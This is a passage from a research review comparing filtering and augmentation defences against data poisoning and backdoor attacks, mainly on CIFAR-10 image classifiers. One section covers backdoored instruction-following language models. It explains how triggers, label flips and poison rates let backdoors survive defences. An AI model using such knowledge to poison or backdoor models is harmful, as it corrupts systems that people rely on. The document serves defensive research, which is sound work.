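| Random noise | 29.8% | 66.1% | 20 minutes |
| Patch optimised to do the most harm | 62.7% | 79.9% | About 6 hours |
| Piece of another training image | 25.8% | 25.6% | 17 minutes |

Optimising the patch was slow and barely helped. Noise patches gave good protection against the checkerboard, which is also a kind of noise, but much less against the logo. A defender who trains on artificial triggers therefore has to guess what kind the attacker will use. Pieces of real images worked against both the checkerboard and the logo.

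Training on triggers partly overlaps with mixing, since the version that uses image pieces is equivalent to CutMix. Geiping and colleagues also show that their method becomes mixup when the simulated attacker superimposes a faint copy of the target on each poison.

*Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler version. It skips the simulated attack and puts triggered examples, with their true labels, directly into the training data. The defender can prepare these examples before training starts, without using the network. The defender adds the triggers to images from their own contribution, whose labels should be correct. The method of Geiping and colleagues uses images from the whole pool, so it sometimes adds a harmless trigger to a poisoned airplane image and keeps the incorrect label "bird".

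Agent augmentation arranges such examples to imitate the backfiring effect, in which independent attackers on the same dataset reduce one another's success. The defender invents fake attackers, gives each a unique pattern of randomly coloured pixels, and divides 60% of the defender's images equally among them. The other 40% stay unmarked. Unlike real attackers, the fake ones do not change the labels.

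Against one real attacker on CIFAR-10, agent augmentation lowered the ASR from 92.5% to 7.4%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 78.9%, a far bigger loss than the other methods in this section usually cause. Datta and colleagues generated the fake triggers with the same random procedure as the real ones, so the defender's guess about the type of trigger was exactly right. The logo experiment suggests that a wrong guess could make the defence perform much worse. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their random patterns are only one of many possible kinds of trigger.

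Anyone repeating the experiment would also have to decide how many images to mark. The paper describes the whole 60% as poisoned but gives each fake attacker a poison rate of 0.2, which for a real attacker means marking a fifth of the images.

### NAB: a defensive backdoor for suspected images

*Beating Backdoor Attack at Its Own Game* (Liu, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Yue, 2023) presents Non-adversarial Backdoor (NAB), a defence that allows the attacker's backdoor to form and then suppresses it with a second backdoor.

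The defender first runs a detector to pick out suspicious training images, 5% of the dataset by default. A separate procedure then guesses each one's true label. If the guess differs from the label in the dataset, the defender stamps a 2-by-2 black square in the image's upper left corner and changes its label to the guess. The defender leaves all other images unchanged and trains the model normally.

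In the airplane attack, suppose the detector finds 250 of the 500 poisons. The defender stamps them and relabels them "airplane". The network learns from the 250 missed poisons that the mark means "bird", and from the 250 stamped ones that the mark together with the stamp means "airplane". When the network is in use, the defender stamps every input. The network should then classify a marked airplane as "airplane", and the stamp should have little effect on how it classifies an unmarked picture.

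NAB is therefore partly a filtering method. Detection is easier than in a pure filter because the detector can miss many poisons, but the defender still needs a rough idea of how many there are, as with spectral signatures. Liu and colleagues tried three detectors, and tested this requirement with one of them, SPECTRE, on an attack whose trigger varies from image to image. When the defender flagged 1% of the dataset, the ASR was 1.1% if 1% of the pool was poisoned, but 53.7% if 10% was. Flagging 10% when only 1% was poisoned kept the ASR below 1% but lowered clean accuracy from 94.7% to 90.7%.

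The label guesses also matter. One of the two guessing procedures trains a classifier on trusted data equal to 5% of the training set. The other needs no trusted data and assigns each image to the nearest class centre in the features of a self-supervised network, which learned from images without labels. In a clean-label attack, a poisoned image keeps its correct label, such as a marked bird labelled "bird". A correct guess then matches the existing label and the defender adds no stamp, so NAB needs some wrong guesses to break this kind of backdoor.

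Across five attacks on CIFAR-10, NAB reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 99.5% to 0.5%, and clean accuracy fell by only about 1.6 percentage points. But robust accuracy averaged 73%, so more than a quarter of triggered images still received a wrong label, usually one other than the attacker's target.

Liu and colleagues address this with a second filter that runs while the model is in use. It classifies each input with and without the stamp and rejects the input if the two answers differ. In the same tests, it rejected 94.4% of triggered images and 3.4% of clean ones. With this filter, the model rejected or correctly classified 99.4% of triggered images, and it accepted and correctly classified 91.7% of clean ones. These figures are only relevant where the defender can refuse to answer, which is easier for a photo-sorting service than for a car reading road signs.

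Other researchers have had less success with NAB. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attack by Injecting Proactive Defensive Backdoor*, Wei, Zha and Wu (2024) tested it against seven attacks on CIFAR-10. The average ASR was 11.7%, mostly because one attack succeeded 76.9% of the time. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the average was 99.3%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 0.9%. The two teams used different attacks, poison rates and network types on that dataset, so it is hard to say why their results differ so much.

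### PDB: a stronger backdoor from trusted images

Proactive Defensive Backdoor, or PDB, is the method that Wei and colleagues propose. It has no detector. The defender stamps a set of trusted images instead of suspected ones, and moves each label one place along the list of classes:

h(y) = (y + 1) mod K,

where K is the number of classes. (The "mod K" makes the last class wrap around to the first.) CIFAR-10's list begins airplane, automobile, bird, cat. A stamped airplane therefore gets the label "automobile", and a stamped bird gets "cat". The defender adds these images to the suspect pool and trains on everything.

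When the model is in use, the defender stamps a trigger on each input and moves the model's answer back one class. If the attacker submits an airplane image with their own trigger, the input carries both triggers. If the defender's trigger overrides the attacker's, the network answers "automobile", which the defender changes back to "airplane".

The defender has several ways to make that trigger stronger. The stamp can be large because it needn't be hidden. Its pixels have the value 2, outside the normal range of 0 to 1, so the attacker cannot reproduce it in an ordinary image file. The defender also draws every stamped image five times in each pass through the data and trains on noisy copies. With trusted data equal to 10% of CIFAR-10, this adds 25,000 draws per pass to the usual 50,000, or adds 50,000 if the noisy copies are counted separately. Training took 1,853 seconds, compared with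 919 without a defence and 3,679 for NAB.

Across the seven CIFAR-10 attacks, PDB lowered the average ASR from 95.0% to 0.7% and clean accuracy from 92.9% to 91.4%. In tests of three attacks, it kept the ASR below 2% with 1% to 40% of the pool poisoned. The ASR stayed below 1% when Wei and colleagues imitated an adaptive attacker by enlarging the malicious trigger and poisoning more images. They did not report testing an attacker who exploits the label shift.

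That shift also makes the ASR harder to interpret. Suppose the attacker's trigger works and the network answers "bird". Moving the answer back one place turns it into "automobile", which is still wrong, but would count as a failed attack if the ASR includes only final answers of "bird". The error would show up in robust accuracy. Wei and colleagues do have separate evidence that the stamp suppresses the backdoor, since it greatly reduced the changes that the malicious trigger caused inside the network.

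Neither NAB nor PDB stops the network from learning the attacker's trigger, so anyone who obtains the model and runs it without the stamp is exposed to a working backdoor. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) places PDB among "proactive" defences, which assume a more powerful defender than usual. PDB's defender must control both the training and every input to the finished model.

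### Defensive backdoors that disappear before use

Two methods from 2026 do not need a permanent stamp. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, Kim and Lee (2026) defend language models that follow instructions. They invent four triggers, pair each with a string of random words as the response, and insert each into 1% of the training data. They want the network to represent these backdoors and the attacker's in a similar way. They then train the model on 128 trusted examples to respond normally when the four triggers are present. If the representations have merged, this should disable the attacker's backdoor too.

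In attacks that poisoned 20% of the training data to make Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) respond rudely, the four kinds of trigger had success rates between 83.5% and 96.3%. The defence reduced all four rates to below 1%.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, keep all the training data and add a small side branch to the network that runs from the input straight to the final classifier. Early in training, this branch learned the backdoor more readily than the main network did, because linking a trigger to a label is easier than recognising objects. Extra terms in the training objective push the two branches to learn different things, and the defender deletes the side branch after training. The method needs no trusted data. It is not strictly an augmentation defence, because it leaves the training data unchanged, but it uses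 a similar idea of diverting the backdoor away from the main network. It depends on the backdoor being easier to learn than the real task, and Zhu and colleagues note that complex triggers make this less reliable.

### Requirements and overlap with filtering

The methods place quite different demands on the defender:

| Method | Trusted data | What the defender must guess or assume | Extra training | Changes when the model is in use |
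|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup and CutMix | None | For CutMix, a trigger that a box can cover or cut | No extra images | None |
| DP-InstaHide | None | How many images to mix and how much noise to add | No extra images | None |
| Adversarial training against poisons | None | The type of trigger, or a limit on changes to images | A simulated attack in every batch | None |
| Agent augmentation | The defender's own images | The type of trigger | No extra images; triggers go on existing ones | None |
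| NAB | Optional, for guessing labels | A rough number of poisons | Detection and relabelling first | Stamp every input; optionally reject some |
| PDB | 10% of the training set by default | That the stamp will overpower the attacker's trigger | Each stamped image five times per pass, plus noisy copies | Stamp every input and shift the answer back |
| Merging and breaking triggers | 128 examples | That the network represents all the backdoors similarly | A second stage of training | None |
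| Side branch | None | That the backdoor is easier to learn than the task | A larger network during training | None, once the branch is gone |

NAB is not the only method that combines the two approaches. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes a defence that splits the dataset and then applies adversarial training. Abad and colleagues point out that a defender who detects a poisoned image can remove the trigger and keep the image.

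Even PDB can depend on a filter. Wei and colleagues suggest that a defender without trusted data could obtain some by cleaning a larger dataset. Suppose the cleaning misses an airplane image that carries the attacker's trigger and the label "bird". PDB would add its own trigger and shift the label to "cat", which trains the network to answer "cat" when both triggers are present. When the model is in use, the defender would convert that answer back to "bird", as the attacker wanted. One such image might not matter, but PDB would repeat it five times in every pass through the data.

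## What have direct comparisons of filtering and augmentation found?

Few studies have tested filters and augmentation defences on the same attack. Most date from 2021 or 2022, and each comes from a team that proposed one of the defences. Mixing images clearly beat filtering when the attacker put a visible patch on training images. When the attacker made faint changes to whole images, the better defence varied from test to test.

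In 2020, Borgnia and colleagues argued for strong augmentation without testing a filter. They dismissed filters because of earlier failures and compared mixup and CutMix with DP-SGD, a training method that limits the influence of any single example by clipping each update to the network and adding noise to it. The attack was gradient matching, a form of targeted poisoning that alters training images so that training on them changes the network in the same way as training it to mislabel an image the attacker has chosen. With heavy noise, DP-SGD cut the attack's success rate from 90% to 1%, but clean accuracy fell from 92.1% to 81.6%. With light noise, it kept accuracy at 91.3%, but the attack still succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 45% for mixup at about the same accuracy. This is good evidence that mixup gives protection with less loss of accuracy than DP-SGD, but it doesn't show how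 augmentation compares with filtering.

### The backdoor tests in DP-InstaHide

Spectral signatures and activation clustering entered the comparison a year later, in *DP-InstaHide*. Borgnia and colleagues ran them against three backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10, with 20 runs for each figure:

| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
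| Patch on 10% of the target class | 45.6% | 48.3% | 44.0% | 23.9% | 7.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 65% | 60% | 45% | 25% | 15% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 60% | 65% | 55% | 20% | 10% |

CutMix also had the highest clean accuracy in the patch test, at 95.1%, compared with 94.3% for no defence, 92.3% for spectral signatures and 89.4% for activation clustering.

The figures for the second and third attacks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests that each run counted as a single success or failure. If so, the spectral filter's apparent harm against the hidden trigger (65% rather than 60%) is a difference of one run in 20. CutMix's lead over activation clustering against the same attack is nine runs, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

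The choice of attacks favoured augmentation. All three leave the labels correct, whereas Tran and colleagues developed the spectral filter on attacks that change them. A marked bird labelled "bird" looks much more like the other images in its class than a marked airplane labelled "bird" does. *DP-InstaHide* does not test dirty-label attacks. It also does not report how many poisons the filters caught, so it is unclear whether they missed most of them or caught most and left just enough for the backdoor to survive.

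Borgnia and colleagues also patched every image in the target class, but ran no filters in that test because the class had no unmodified images left to keep. CutMix can still be used in that case, which is an advantage, but only against an attacker who controls a whole class.

### The targeted-poisoning tests

The same paper has separate results for targeted poisoning, including the feature collision attack described earlier. Convex polytope is a stronger, related attack that surrounds the chosen image with poisons in feature space.

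| Attack | No defence | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80% | 70% | 45% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex polytope | 95% | 90% | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Gradient matching | 90% | 95% | 30% | 45% | 75% |

The feature collision attack succeeded in one of 20 runs against either kind of mixing, compared with nine against activation clustering. For the convex polytope attack, activation clustering and mixup differed by one successful run.

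The last row combines figures that Borgnia and colleagues report in different places. The undefended rate comes from their 2020 paper, which used the same set-up. When they compare augmentation with filters on gradient matching, the only augmentation they list is four-way mixup, at 5%. Activation clustering's 30% is much worse than that, but better than the results for ordinary mixup and CutMix.

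The 5% for mixup is also the figure for an ordinary attacker; the figure for an adaptive one is 55%. The comparison lists an attack success rate of 86.25% for DP-SGD, which is close to the 86% that the 2020 paper reports for an adaptive attacker and well above the 77% for an ordinary one. The table may therefore be comparing mixup's result against an ordinary attacker with DP-SGD's result against an adaptive one.

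### Filters that know the number of poisons

Geiping and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Borgnia's, kept more conditions equal across defences. They ran every defence on the same 20 trials, with the same network and 40 passes through the data, and gave none of them trusted images. They also supplied the spectral filter with the exact number of poisoned images.

The checkerboard and logo attacks described earlier poisoned 5% of the whole pool. The filters did no better against them than in *DP-InstaHide*:

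| Defence | ASR, checkerboard | ASR, logo | Clean accuracy, checkerboard | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% | 17 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 68.6% | 83.9% | 77.3% | 23 minutes |
| Activation clustering | 79.7% | 86.8% | 81.1% | 29 minutes |
| Pieces of other images (CutMix) | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% | 17 minutes |

The spectral filter's clean accuracy was probably low because it discarded three-quarters of the training images. The poisons were 5 per cent of CIFAR-10, or 2,500 images, which is half of one class. The filter was given this exact count, which should have helped, but it removes 1.5 times that number from every class. That is 3,750 of the 5,000 images in each class, which leaves 12,500 of the original 50,000. The timing fits this explanation, because filtering and retraining together added only about six minutes to a 17-minute job. With the same number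 of passes, the final network would also have taken a quarter as many training steps.

A cut-off that removed fewer examples would have preserved accuracy but probably not stopped the attack. The spectral score measures distance from the class average. If half of a class is poisoned, that average lies midway between the clean and poisoned groups, so both are equally far from it and the score cannot separate them. The filter's failure to lower the ASR is therefore a fair result for this attack, but not a good guide to how the filter would perform at lower poison rates.

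Augmentation also had some advantages. Geiping and colleagues tried four kinds of defensive patch but only one setting for each filter, and they chose the size range of their noise patches with the trigger's size in mind.

Filtering easily outperformed augmentation in another test by the same team. The defender retrained only the last layer of a pre-trained network. The attacker used a targeted attack called bullseye polytope, which arranges poisons around the chosen image in feature space so that it lies near their centre. The poisons made up 1% of the pool.

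| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 minutes |
| Adversarial training against poisons, 25% pretend poisons | 90% | 91.2% | 31 minutes |
| Adversarial training against poisons, 75% pretend poisons | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |

Geiping and colleagues describe their method as matching the filters in this test. The gap between 0% and 10% is only two runs, but their method lowered accuracy by more than three points and took over four times as long as the spectral filter. They point out that the setting is ideal for filters because so many poisons are clustered around one image. The filters also faced an easier attack. The attacker knew the defended network and prepared the poisons on it, but the paper describes no attempt to evade the filters.

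Comparing success rates across papers can be misleading. Spectral signatures stopped every bullseye polytope attack in Geiping and colleagues' tests, yet let through 90% of the convex polytope attacks in *DP-InstaHide*. The attacks are closely related, but the two papers used different set-ups, and only Geiping and colleagues say that they gave the defence the number of poisons.

### A backdoor with no visible patch

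One argument for augmentation is that a filter needs an extra training run. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, proposed a filter that doesn't. Their method, EPIC, works during ordinary training:

1. Train for a warm-up period on all the data.
2. Within each class, compare the gradients of the images, meaning the direction in which each one pushes the network.
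3. Choose a set of representative images and assign every image to the representative with the most similar gradient.
4. Drop any representative that no other image joined, continue training, and repeat every few passes.

EPIC relies on an observation about the gradient matching attack. Yang and colleagues found that, in networks trained from scratch, the smallest group of poisons that could carry out the attack alone contained only 8% of them. The gradients of those poisons were unlike any others in their class, which left them isolated, so EPIC dropped them.

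In a 40-pass test against gradient matching, EPIC's mildest setting lowered the attack's success rate from 25% to 2.7%, with 90.9% clean accuracy. Training took 22 minutes with EPIC, compared with 15 with no defence, 31 with activation clustering and 40 with spectral signatures. Adversarial training against poisons, which used half of each batch as simulated poisons, lowered the success rate to 1% with 90.7% accuracy, but took two hours. The attack could change each pixel by only half as much as in the earlier papers.

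The same three researchers, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, also published an augmentation defence in 2022, *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*. It adds to each training image the largest change that leaves the network's prediction roughly the same, then adds fresh random noise in every pass. They tested it against Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack whose trigger patch appears only on test images. The poisoned training images carry faint changes that train the network to respond to the patch.

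| Defence | Kind | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 83.5% | 91.6% |
| Strong augmentation, citing *DP-InstaHide* | Augmentation | 69.8% | 91.3% |
| Spectral signatures | Filter | 37.2% | 89.9% |
| Activation clustering | Filter | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| EPIC, mildest setting | Filter | 23.9% | 89.6% |
| Friendly noise plus two-valued random noise | Augmentation | 21.5% | 89.8% |

These results reverse the ranking from the patch tests. Spectral signatures roughly halved the ASR and lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, while strong augmentation did little. These training images contain no patch for CutMix to cut out, and the attack's designers had made the poisons survive ordinary crops and flips. But the new noise defence, which is also augmentation, did about as well as the best-balanced filter. The outcome depends at least as much on whether the defence suits the attack as on whether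 it removes data.

Liu and colleagues report searching eight combinations of settings for the noise in their own defence, but they don't report a comparable search for the other defences. Extra tuning could explain a small lead over EPIC, but probably not the 33-point gap between spectral signatures and strong augmentation.

### SPECTRE with 500 and 5,000 poisons

A filter's strength in a comparison can also depend on how many poisons it faces. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) counted how many poisoned CIFAR-10 images SPECTRE caught under three attacks. BadNets, from Gu and colleagues, adds a patch to each poisoned image. Of the other two attacks, one blends in a faint picture and the other adds wavy stripes.

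| Attack | Missed out of 500 | Missed out of 5,000 | ASR with no defence | ASR after filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 12 | 741 | 99.0% | 93.1% |
| Blended picture | 8 | 176 | 93.5% | 39.7% |
| Stripes | 11 | 151 | 96.0% | 98.2% |

The final column almost certainly refers to the larger attacks, although the text also mentions 500 poisons there. SPECTRE caught 97% of the striped images but had no effect on the ASR, because the remaining 151 were enough for the attack to work.

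Niu and colleagues conclude that SPECTRE weakens as the number of poisons increases. The share of poisons it caught fell from 98% to 85% for BadNets but barely changed for the other two attacks. The number it missed certainly grew, but the poison rate may not have changed. The smaller count is for a side dataset, which elsewhere in the paper is a 10% sample of the training images. If it was the same size here, the rate was the same in both cases, with 500 poisons in 5,000 images and 5,000 in 50,000.

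Their own defence, PUD, lowered the ASR to about 1% on all three attacks. PUD includes filtering, since it runs SPECTRE and then repairs the network by fine-tuning it on images altered to fool it, with their true labels. In a backdoored network, these images have similar features to triggered ones, so the fine-tuning works much like adding triggered examples with correct labels. PUD's lead over SPECTRE is therefore evidence for combining filtering and augmentation rather than for replacing one with the other.

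### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly compare filters with other filters. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* still relies on the 2021 work of Borgnia and colleagues for mixing-based augmentation.

An augmentation method that outperforms older filters has not necessarily outperformed filtering in general, because those filters did poorly in some recent tests. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), activation clustering caught none of the poisons in a CIFAR-10 test with 10% poisoning. Spectral signatures ranked them barely better than chance, scoring 0.545 where random ranking scores 0.5. The paper attributes the clustering failure to a rule about minority clusters but does not explain the spectral signatures result. Performance also depends on the attack. In *RPP* (2026), spectral signatures detected 93%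 of BadNets poisons but only 12% of those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack.

Newer filters do better on some of the hard cases. *SAGE* (2026) needs a starting set of verified examples, which the defenders in the 2021 and 2022 tests did not have. With 1% of the pool poisoned, ASR after filtering was 13% on Narcissus and between 27% and 46% on three other clean-label attacks, with clean accuracy of about 93% to 95%. Another filter, FLARE, had the lowest ASR on those three attacks, but its clean accuracy was only 46% to 55% across all four attacks.

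*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) adds two controls in tests on spoken commands: a perfect filter, which removes every poison and nothing else, and a random filter. The perfect filter gives the best result any filter could achieve, and the random filter shows the effect of just shrinking the dataset. Spectral signatures removed 70% of the poisons and 43% of the clean recordings, yet the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time. With these controls, the 2021 studies could have separated the effect of poor detection from the effect of losing data.

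Some researchers now use mixing as a supplement. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) defends networks that learn partly from unlabelled images. Its first two steps cut the ASR from 90% to 1%, and it then adds mixup to recover lost accuracy. (The "filter" in its title blurs images and does not remove any.)

### What each study held equal

The inequalities do not all push in the same direction:

| Comparison | Shared conditions | Unequal conditions | Likely direction |
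|---|---|---|---|
| Borgnia and colleagues, backdoors | 20 runs; no trusted data | Only attacks with correct labels | Towards augmentation |
| Borgnia and colleagues, gradient matching | 20 runs; no trusted data | Only the strongest mixup listed, against an unaware attacker | Towards augmentation |
| Geiping and colleagues, patches | Same trials; 40 passes; no trusted data | Half the target class poisoned; four kinds of defensive patch | Towards augmentation |
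| Geiping and colleagues, last layer only | Same trials; no trusted data | Exact poison count for the spectral filter; crowded poisons; no attempt to evade filters | Towards filters |
| Yang and colleagues, gradient matching | Same attack; 40 passes; no trusted data | An attack that suits EPIC's assumption about isolated poisons | Towards EPIC |
| Liu and colleagues, Sleeper Agent | 24 poisoned datasets; 40 passes for most defences | No patch in the training images; a settings search for their own method | Away from CutMix; towards friendly noise |
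| Niu and colleagues, filters and PUD | Same attacks | Network repair on top of SPECTRE | Towards PUD |

Unequal access to trusted data rarely made these comparisons unfair, because most of the studies did not give any defence trusted data. It is harder to judge whether the tuning was fair, since few of the papers report how much effort went into tuning the rival methods.

### The arguments for each side

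Borgnia and colleagues claim that augmentation balances security and accuracy better than filtering, and takes less time because it needs no extra training run. Both claims hold for CutMix against visible patches, where it protected the network with little or no loss of accuracy or added time, but neither holds for every augmentation defence. Four-way mixup reduced accuracy by more than four points, and adversarial training against poisons took several times as long as the filters.

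Geiping and colleagues add that filters need a lot of tuning, rely on poisons being rare, and are vulnerable to adaptive attackers. Augmentation is also vulnerable to adaptive attackers, as the results for four-way mixup show.

The main argument for filters is that they don't change the training procedure. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that filters are easy to deploy before training, whereas robust training changes procedures that developers have tuned for accuracy. A filter also flags specific examples as poisoned. The defender can then investigate where they came from, keep them out of other models, or use them to make the network unlearn the backdoor, as PUD does.

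That benefit depends on how many of the flagged examples are poisoned. In *RPP*, spectral signatures caught 93.1% of BadNets poisons but also flagged 5.6% of clean images. At these rates, in a pool of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, the filter would flag about 466 poisons and 2,772 clean images, so only about one in seven of the images an investigator checked would be poisoned.

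## How should the defender's data be shared out between methods?

Most of the comparisons so far gave the defender no data of their own. But when several parties pool their data, the defender usually contributes some of it, and a comparison has to specify how each defence may use that share. An augmentation defence can add harmless triggers to the defender's images. A filter such as spectral signatures has no obvious use for these images, and scores them as possibly poisoned along with everyone else's.

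### The 50% rule

Datta and Shadbolt, two members of the team behind agent augmentation, let augmentation defences use half of the defender's images and leave the other half clean. They state this rule in *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* (2022) and repeat it in *Low-Loss Subspace Compression for Clean Gains against Multi-Agent Backdoor Attacks* (2022). In their example, the defender share, V_d, is 0.8, so 0.4 of the pool stays clean and 0.4 goes to augmentation.

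They use all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the usual test set. The defender therefore has 48,000 images and can augment 24,000. In their version of adversarial training against poisons, the defender makes 20 random triggers and gives each an equal number of images:

60,000 × 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ 20 = 1,200.

The 1,200 images may not all carry the trigger. Datta and Shadbolt also set a poison rate of 0.4 for these images. For a real attacker, that would mean adding the trigger to 40% of the images contributed, or 480 here. The defender also holds back a fifth of the pool for validation, which would reduce either figure.

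The rule's one clear advantage is that it keeps the pool the same size. The run without a defence uses all 48,000 of the defender's images unmodified, and the augmented run uses the same images with triggers added to up to half of them. Both pools have 60,000 images and the same number of poisons.

Filters fare less well under this arrangement, which mostly helps augmentation. Datta and Shadbolt chose a large V_d because some defences need to sample from the defender's images, and they describe the result as lenient on defenders and harsh on attackers. Their spectral filter removes the top 5 scores when there is one attacker and the top 500 when there are 100. Each attacker has 66 poisoned images in the pool. If the filter removes 5 images per class, as the method's class-by-class scoring suggests, it leaves at least 61 of a single attacker's 66 poisons, even with a perfect ranking. With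 100 attackers there are 6,600 poisons, and removing 500 images per class would catch at most 5,000. The rule of Tran and colleagues would remove 99 images per class for 66 poisons.

A filter could also make better use of the defender's share. If the defender trusts their own 48,000 images, the filter only needs to search the other 12,000, so it would never discard a trusted image. The papers don't describe any such step in their filters.

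The rule is also unclear for CutMix. Datta and Shadbolt count CutMix among the defences that get half of the defender's images, but also say that it works on each batch during training. If CutMix mixes every image in a batch, the 50% limit has no effect. If it mixes only the defender's 24,000 images, it never cuts up an attacker's image, so it is much less able to separate the trigger from the target label.

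### A different split for agent augmentation

Agent augmentation does not follow the 50% rule. *Low-Loss Subspace Compression* uses 50% triggered images for adversarial training, but for agent augmentation it keeps the split of 40% clean and 60% triggered images from the 2021 work of Datta and colleagues. The paper describes the difference between the two defences as the number of fake attackers, 200 compared with 20, but the share of triggered images also differs, so either difference could explain a gap between their results.

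The same paper is inconsistent about V_d. Its description of the experiments gives 0.1, while its explanation of the 50% rule and its formula for images per trigger use 0.8. The second figure may be a leftover from *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor*, which used 0.8 for its tests of defences and 0.1 for several other experiments. The choice makes a large difference:

| Quantity, for a pool of 60,000 | V_d = 0.8 | V_d = 0.1 |
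|---|---|---|
| Defender's images | 48,000 | 6,000 |
| Other contributors' images | 12,000 | 54,000 |
| Set aside for triggers under the 50% rule | 24,000 | 3,000 |
| Images for each of 20 triggers | 1,200 | 150 |
| Set aside for triggers in agent augmentation | 28,800 | 3,600 |
| Images for each of 200 fake attackers | 144 | 18 |

Each fake attacker has 18 images, so if the stated poison rate of 0.2 is taken literally, each fake trigger would appear on three or four of them. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which V_d the researchers used.

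### What "equal" could mean

A fair comparison might give each method the same trusted data, the same final dataset size, the same number of gradient steps (updates to the network), or the same total computation. These goals conflict. Suppose 1,000 of the 50,000 examples in a pool are poisoned, and every training run makes 40 passes through its data. The filter trains one network on the full pool, removes 1,500 examples, including 900 poisoned ones, and trains again on the rest. One augmentation defence is CutMix, and another adds 50,000 correctly labelled examples with harmless triggers.

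| Method | Trusted examples needed | Final dataset | Poison rate, whole pool | Examples processed in the final run | Examples processed in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 50,000 | 2% | 2.00 million | 2.00 million |
| CutMix | 0 | 50,000 | 2% | 2.00 million | 2.00 million |
| Filter | 0 | 48,500 | 0.2% | 1.94 million | 3.94 million |
| Added triggered examples | 50,000, or fewer with repeats | 100,000 | 1% | 4.00 million | 4.00 million |

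If the final datasets had to be the same size, the filter would need 1,500 clean replacement examples, which would require trusted data. The augmentation defence would have to put triggers on existing examples instead of adding new ones, leaving fewer examples without triggers to learn from.

Equal gradient steps would cut the larger dataset to 20 passes, so the network would see each original example half as often. If the total computation had to match the undefended run, the filter would have to split 2 million examples between two training runs, leaving about 20 passes for each. That might produce a poorly trained final network. (The right length of training is a separate problem.)

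Giving every defence the same amount of trusted data causes a different problem, because CutMix has no special use for it. If each defence received 5,000 trusted images, CutMix would just treat them as ordinary training images, while other defences might use them to set a threshold or carry triggers.

The best solution is probably to give every defender the same information and let them use it as well as their method allows. A defender who knows which 48,000 images are trustworthy should be able to exempt them from filtering, or choose how many to mark when using augmentation. Computation can then be reported for each defence. Abad and colleagues recommend giving each defence's running time alongside that of an undefended run on the same hardware, which few papers do. They also found that defences in every category commonly need auxiliary models, which can take a lot of computation to train.

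### Dilution

In the example above, adding 50,000 clean examples lowered the poison rate from 2% to 1%. Adding 50,000 ordinary photographs would have lowered it by the same amount, so the harmless triggers did not cause the drop. An augmentation defence that enlarges the dataset may therefore get some of its benefit from dilution.

The added examples have to be clean. If the defender copies the whole pool and alters the copies, the 1,000 poisons become 2,000 and the poison rate stays at 2%. The defender therefore needs either trusted data or a filter to dilute the poison substantially.

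The effect of dilution also depends on how the experimenter fixes the length of training. With 40 passes through either dataset, the network processes each poison 40 times, for a total of 40,000, and the extra examples only add training that competes with the attack. With equal gradient steps, the network processes each poison in the larger dataset only 20 times, even though the poison rate is 1% in both cases.

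It is hard to predict how much this matters. Halving the number of poisons in the airplane attack lowered the ASR by about 15 points. Doubling the clean data differs because it leaves all the poisons in place, but the result suggests that dilution alone could produce an apparent gain of ten or fifteen points.

Filtering lowers the poison rate far more efficiently than dilution. After the filter removes 900 poisons and 600 clean examples, 100 poisons remain among 48,500 examples, or about 0.2%. To reach that rate by dilution, the defender would need to add 435,000 clean examples to the original pool.

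In 2021, Datta and colleagues noted that adversarial training enlarges the dataset at each step and so dilutes the attacker's trigger. They added CutMix as a baseline to compensate, but it is a poor control because it leaves the number of examples unchanged and is itself a defence. Its results therefore cannot show what plain extra data would have done.

### Control runs

Four extra training runs would separate most of these effects:

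| Control run | Compare it with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Add 50,000 clean examples without triggers | Adding 50,000 with triggers | The effect of the triggers |
| Remove 1,500 examples at random | Removing the 1,500 that the filter chose | The effect of choosing well |
| Train on the trusted data alone | Any defence that also uses the untrusted data | Whether the untrusted data are worth the risk |
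| Apply the defence to a pool with no poison | Ordinary training on the same pool | What the defence costs when there is no attack |

Suppose the ASR is 90% with no defence, 78% with plain extra examples and 15% with triggered ones. Dilution and extra data then account for 12 points of the drop, and the triggers for 63. The two sets of added examples should use the same underlying images, or a difference in variety could be mistaken for an effect of the triggers. When the defender marks existing images, as under the 50% rule, the undefended run is already this control.

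Random removal would remove about 30 poisons on average and leave the poison rate at 2%. The experimenter should match the number of images it removes from each class to the filter's, because a filter that takes most of its images from one class can damage accuracy on that class even if it removes few images in total.

Training on trusted data alone is the most revealing control when V_d is large. A defender with 48,000 clean CIFAR-10 images has only 2,000 fewer than the standard training set, and can avoid the attack by training only on those images. A complicated defence is useful here only if the remaining 12,000 images improve the model.

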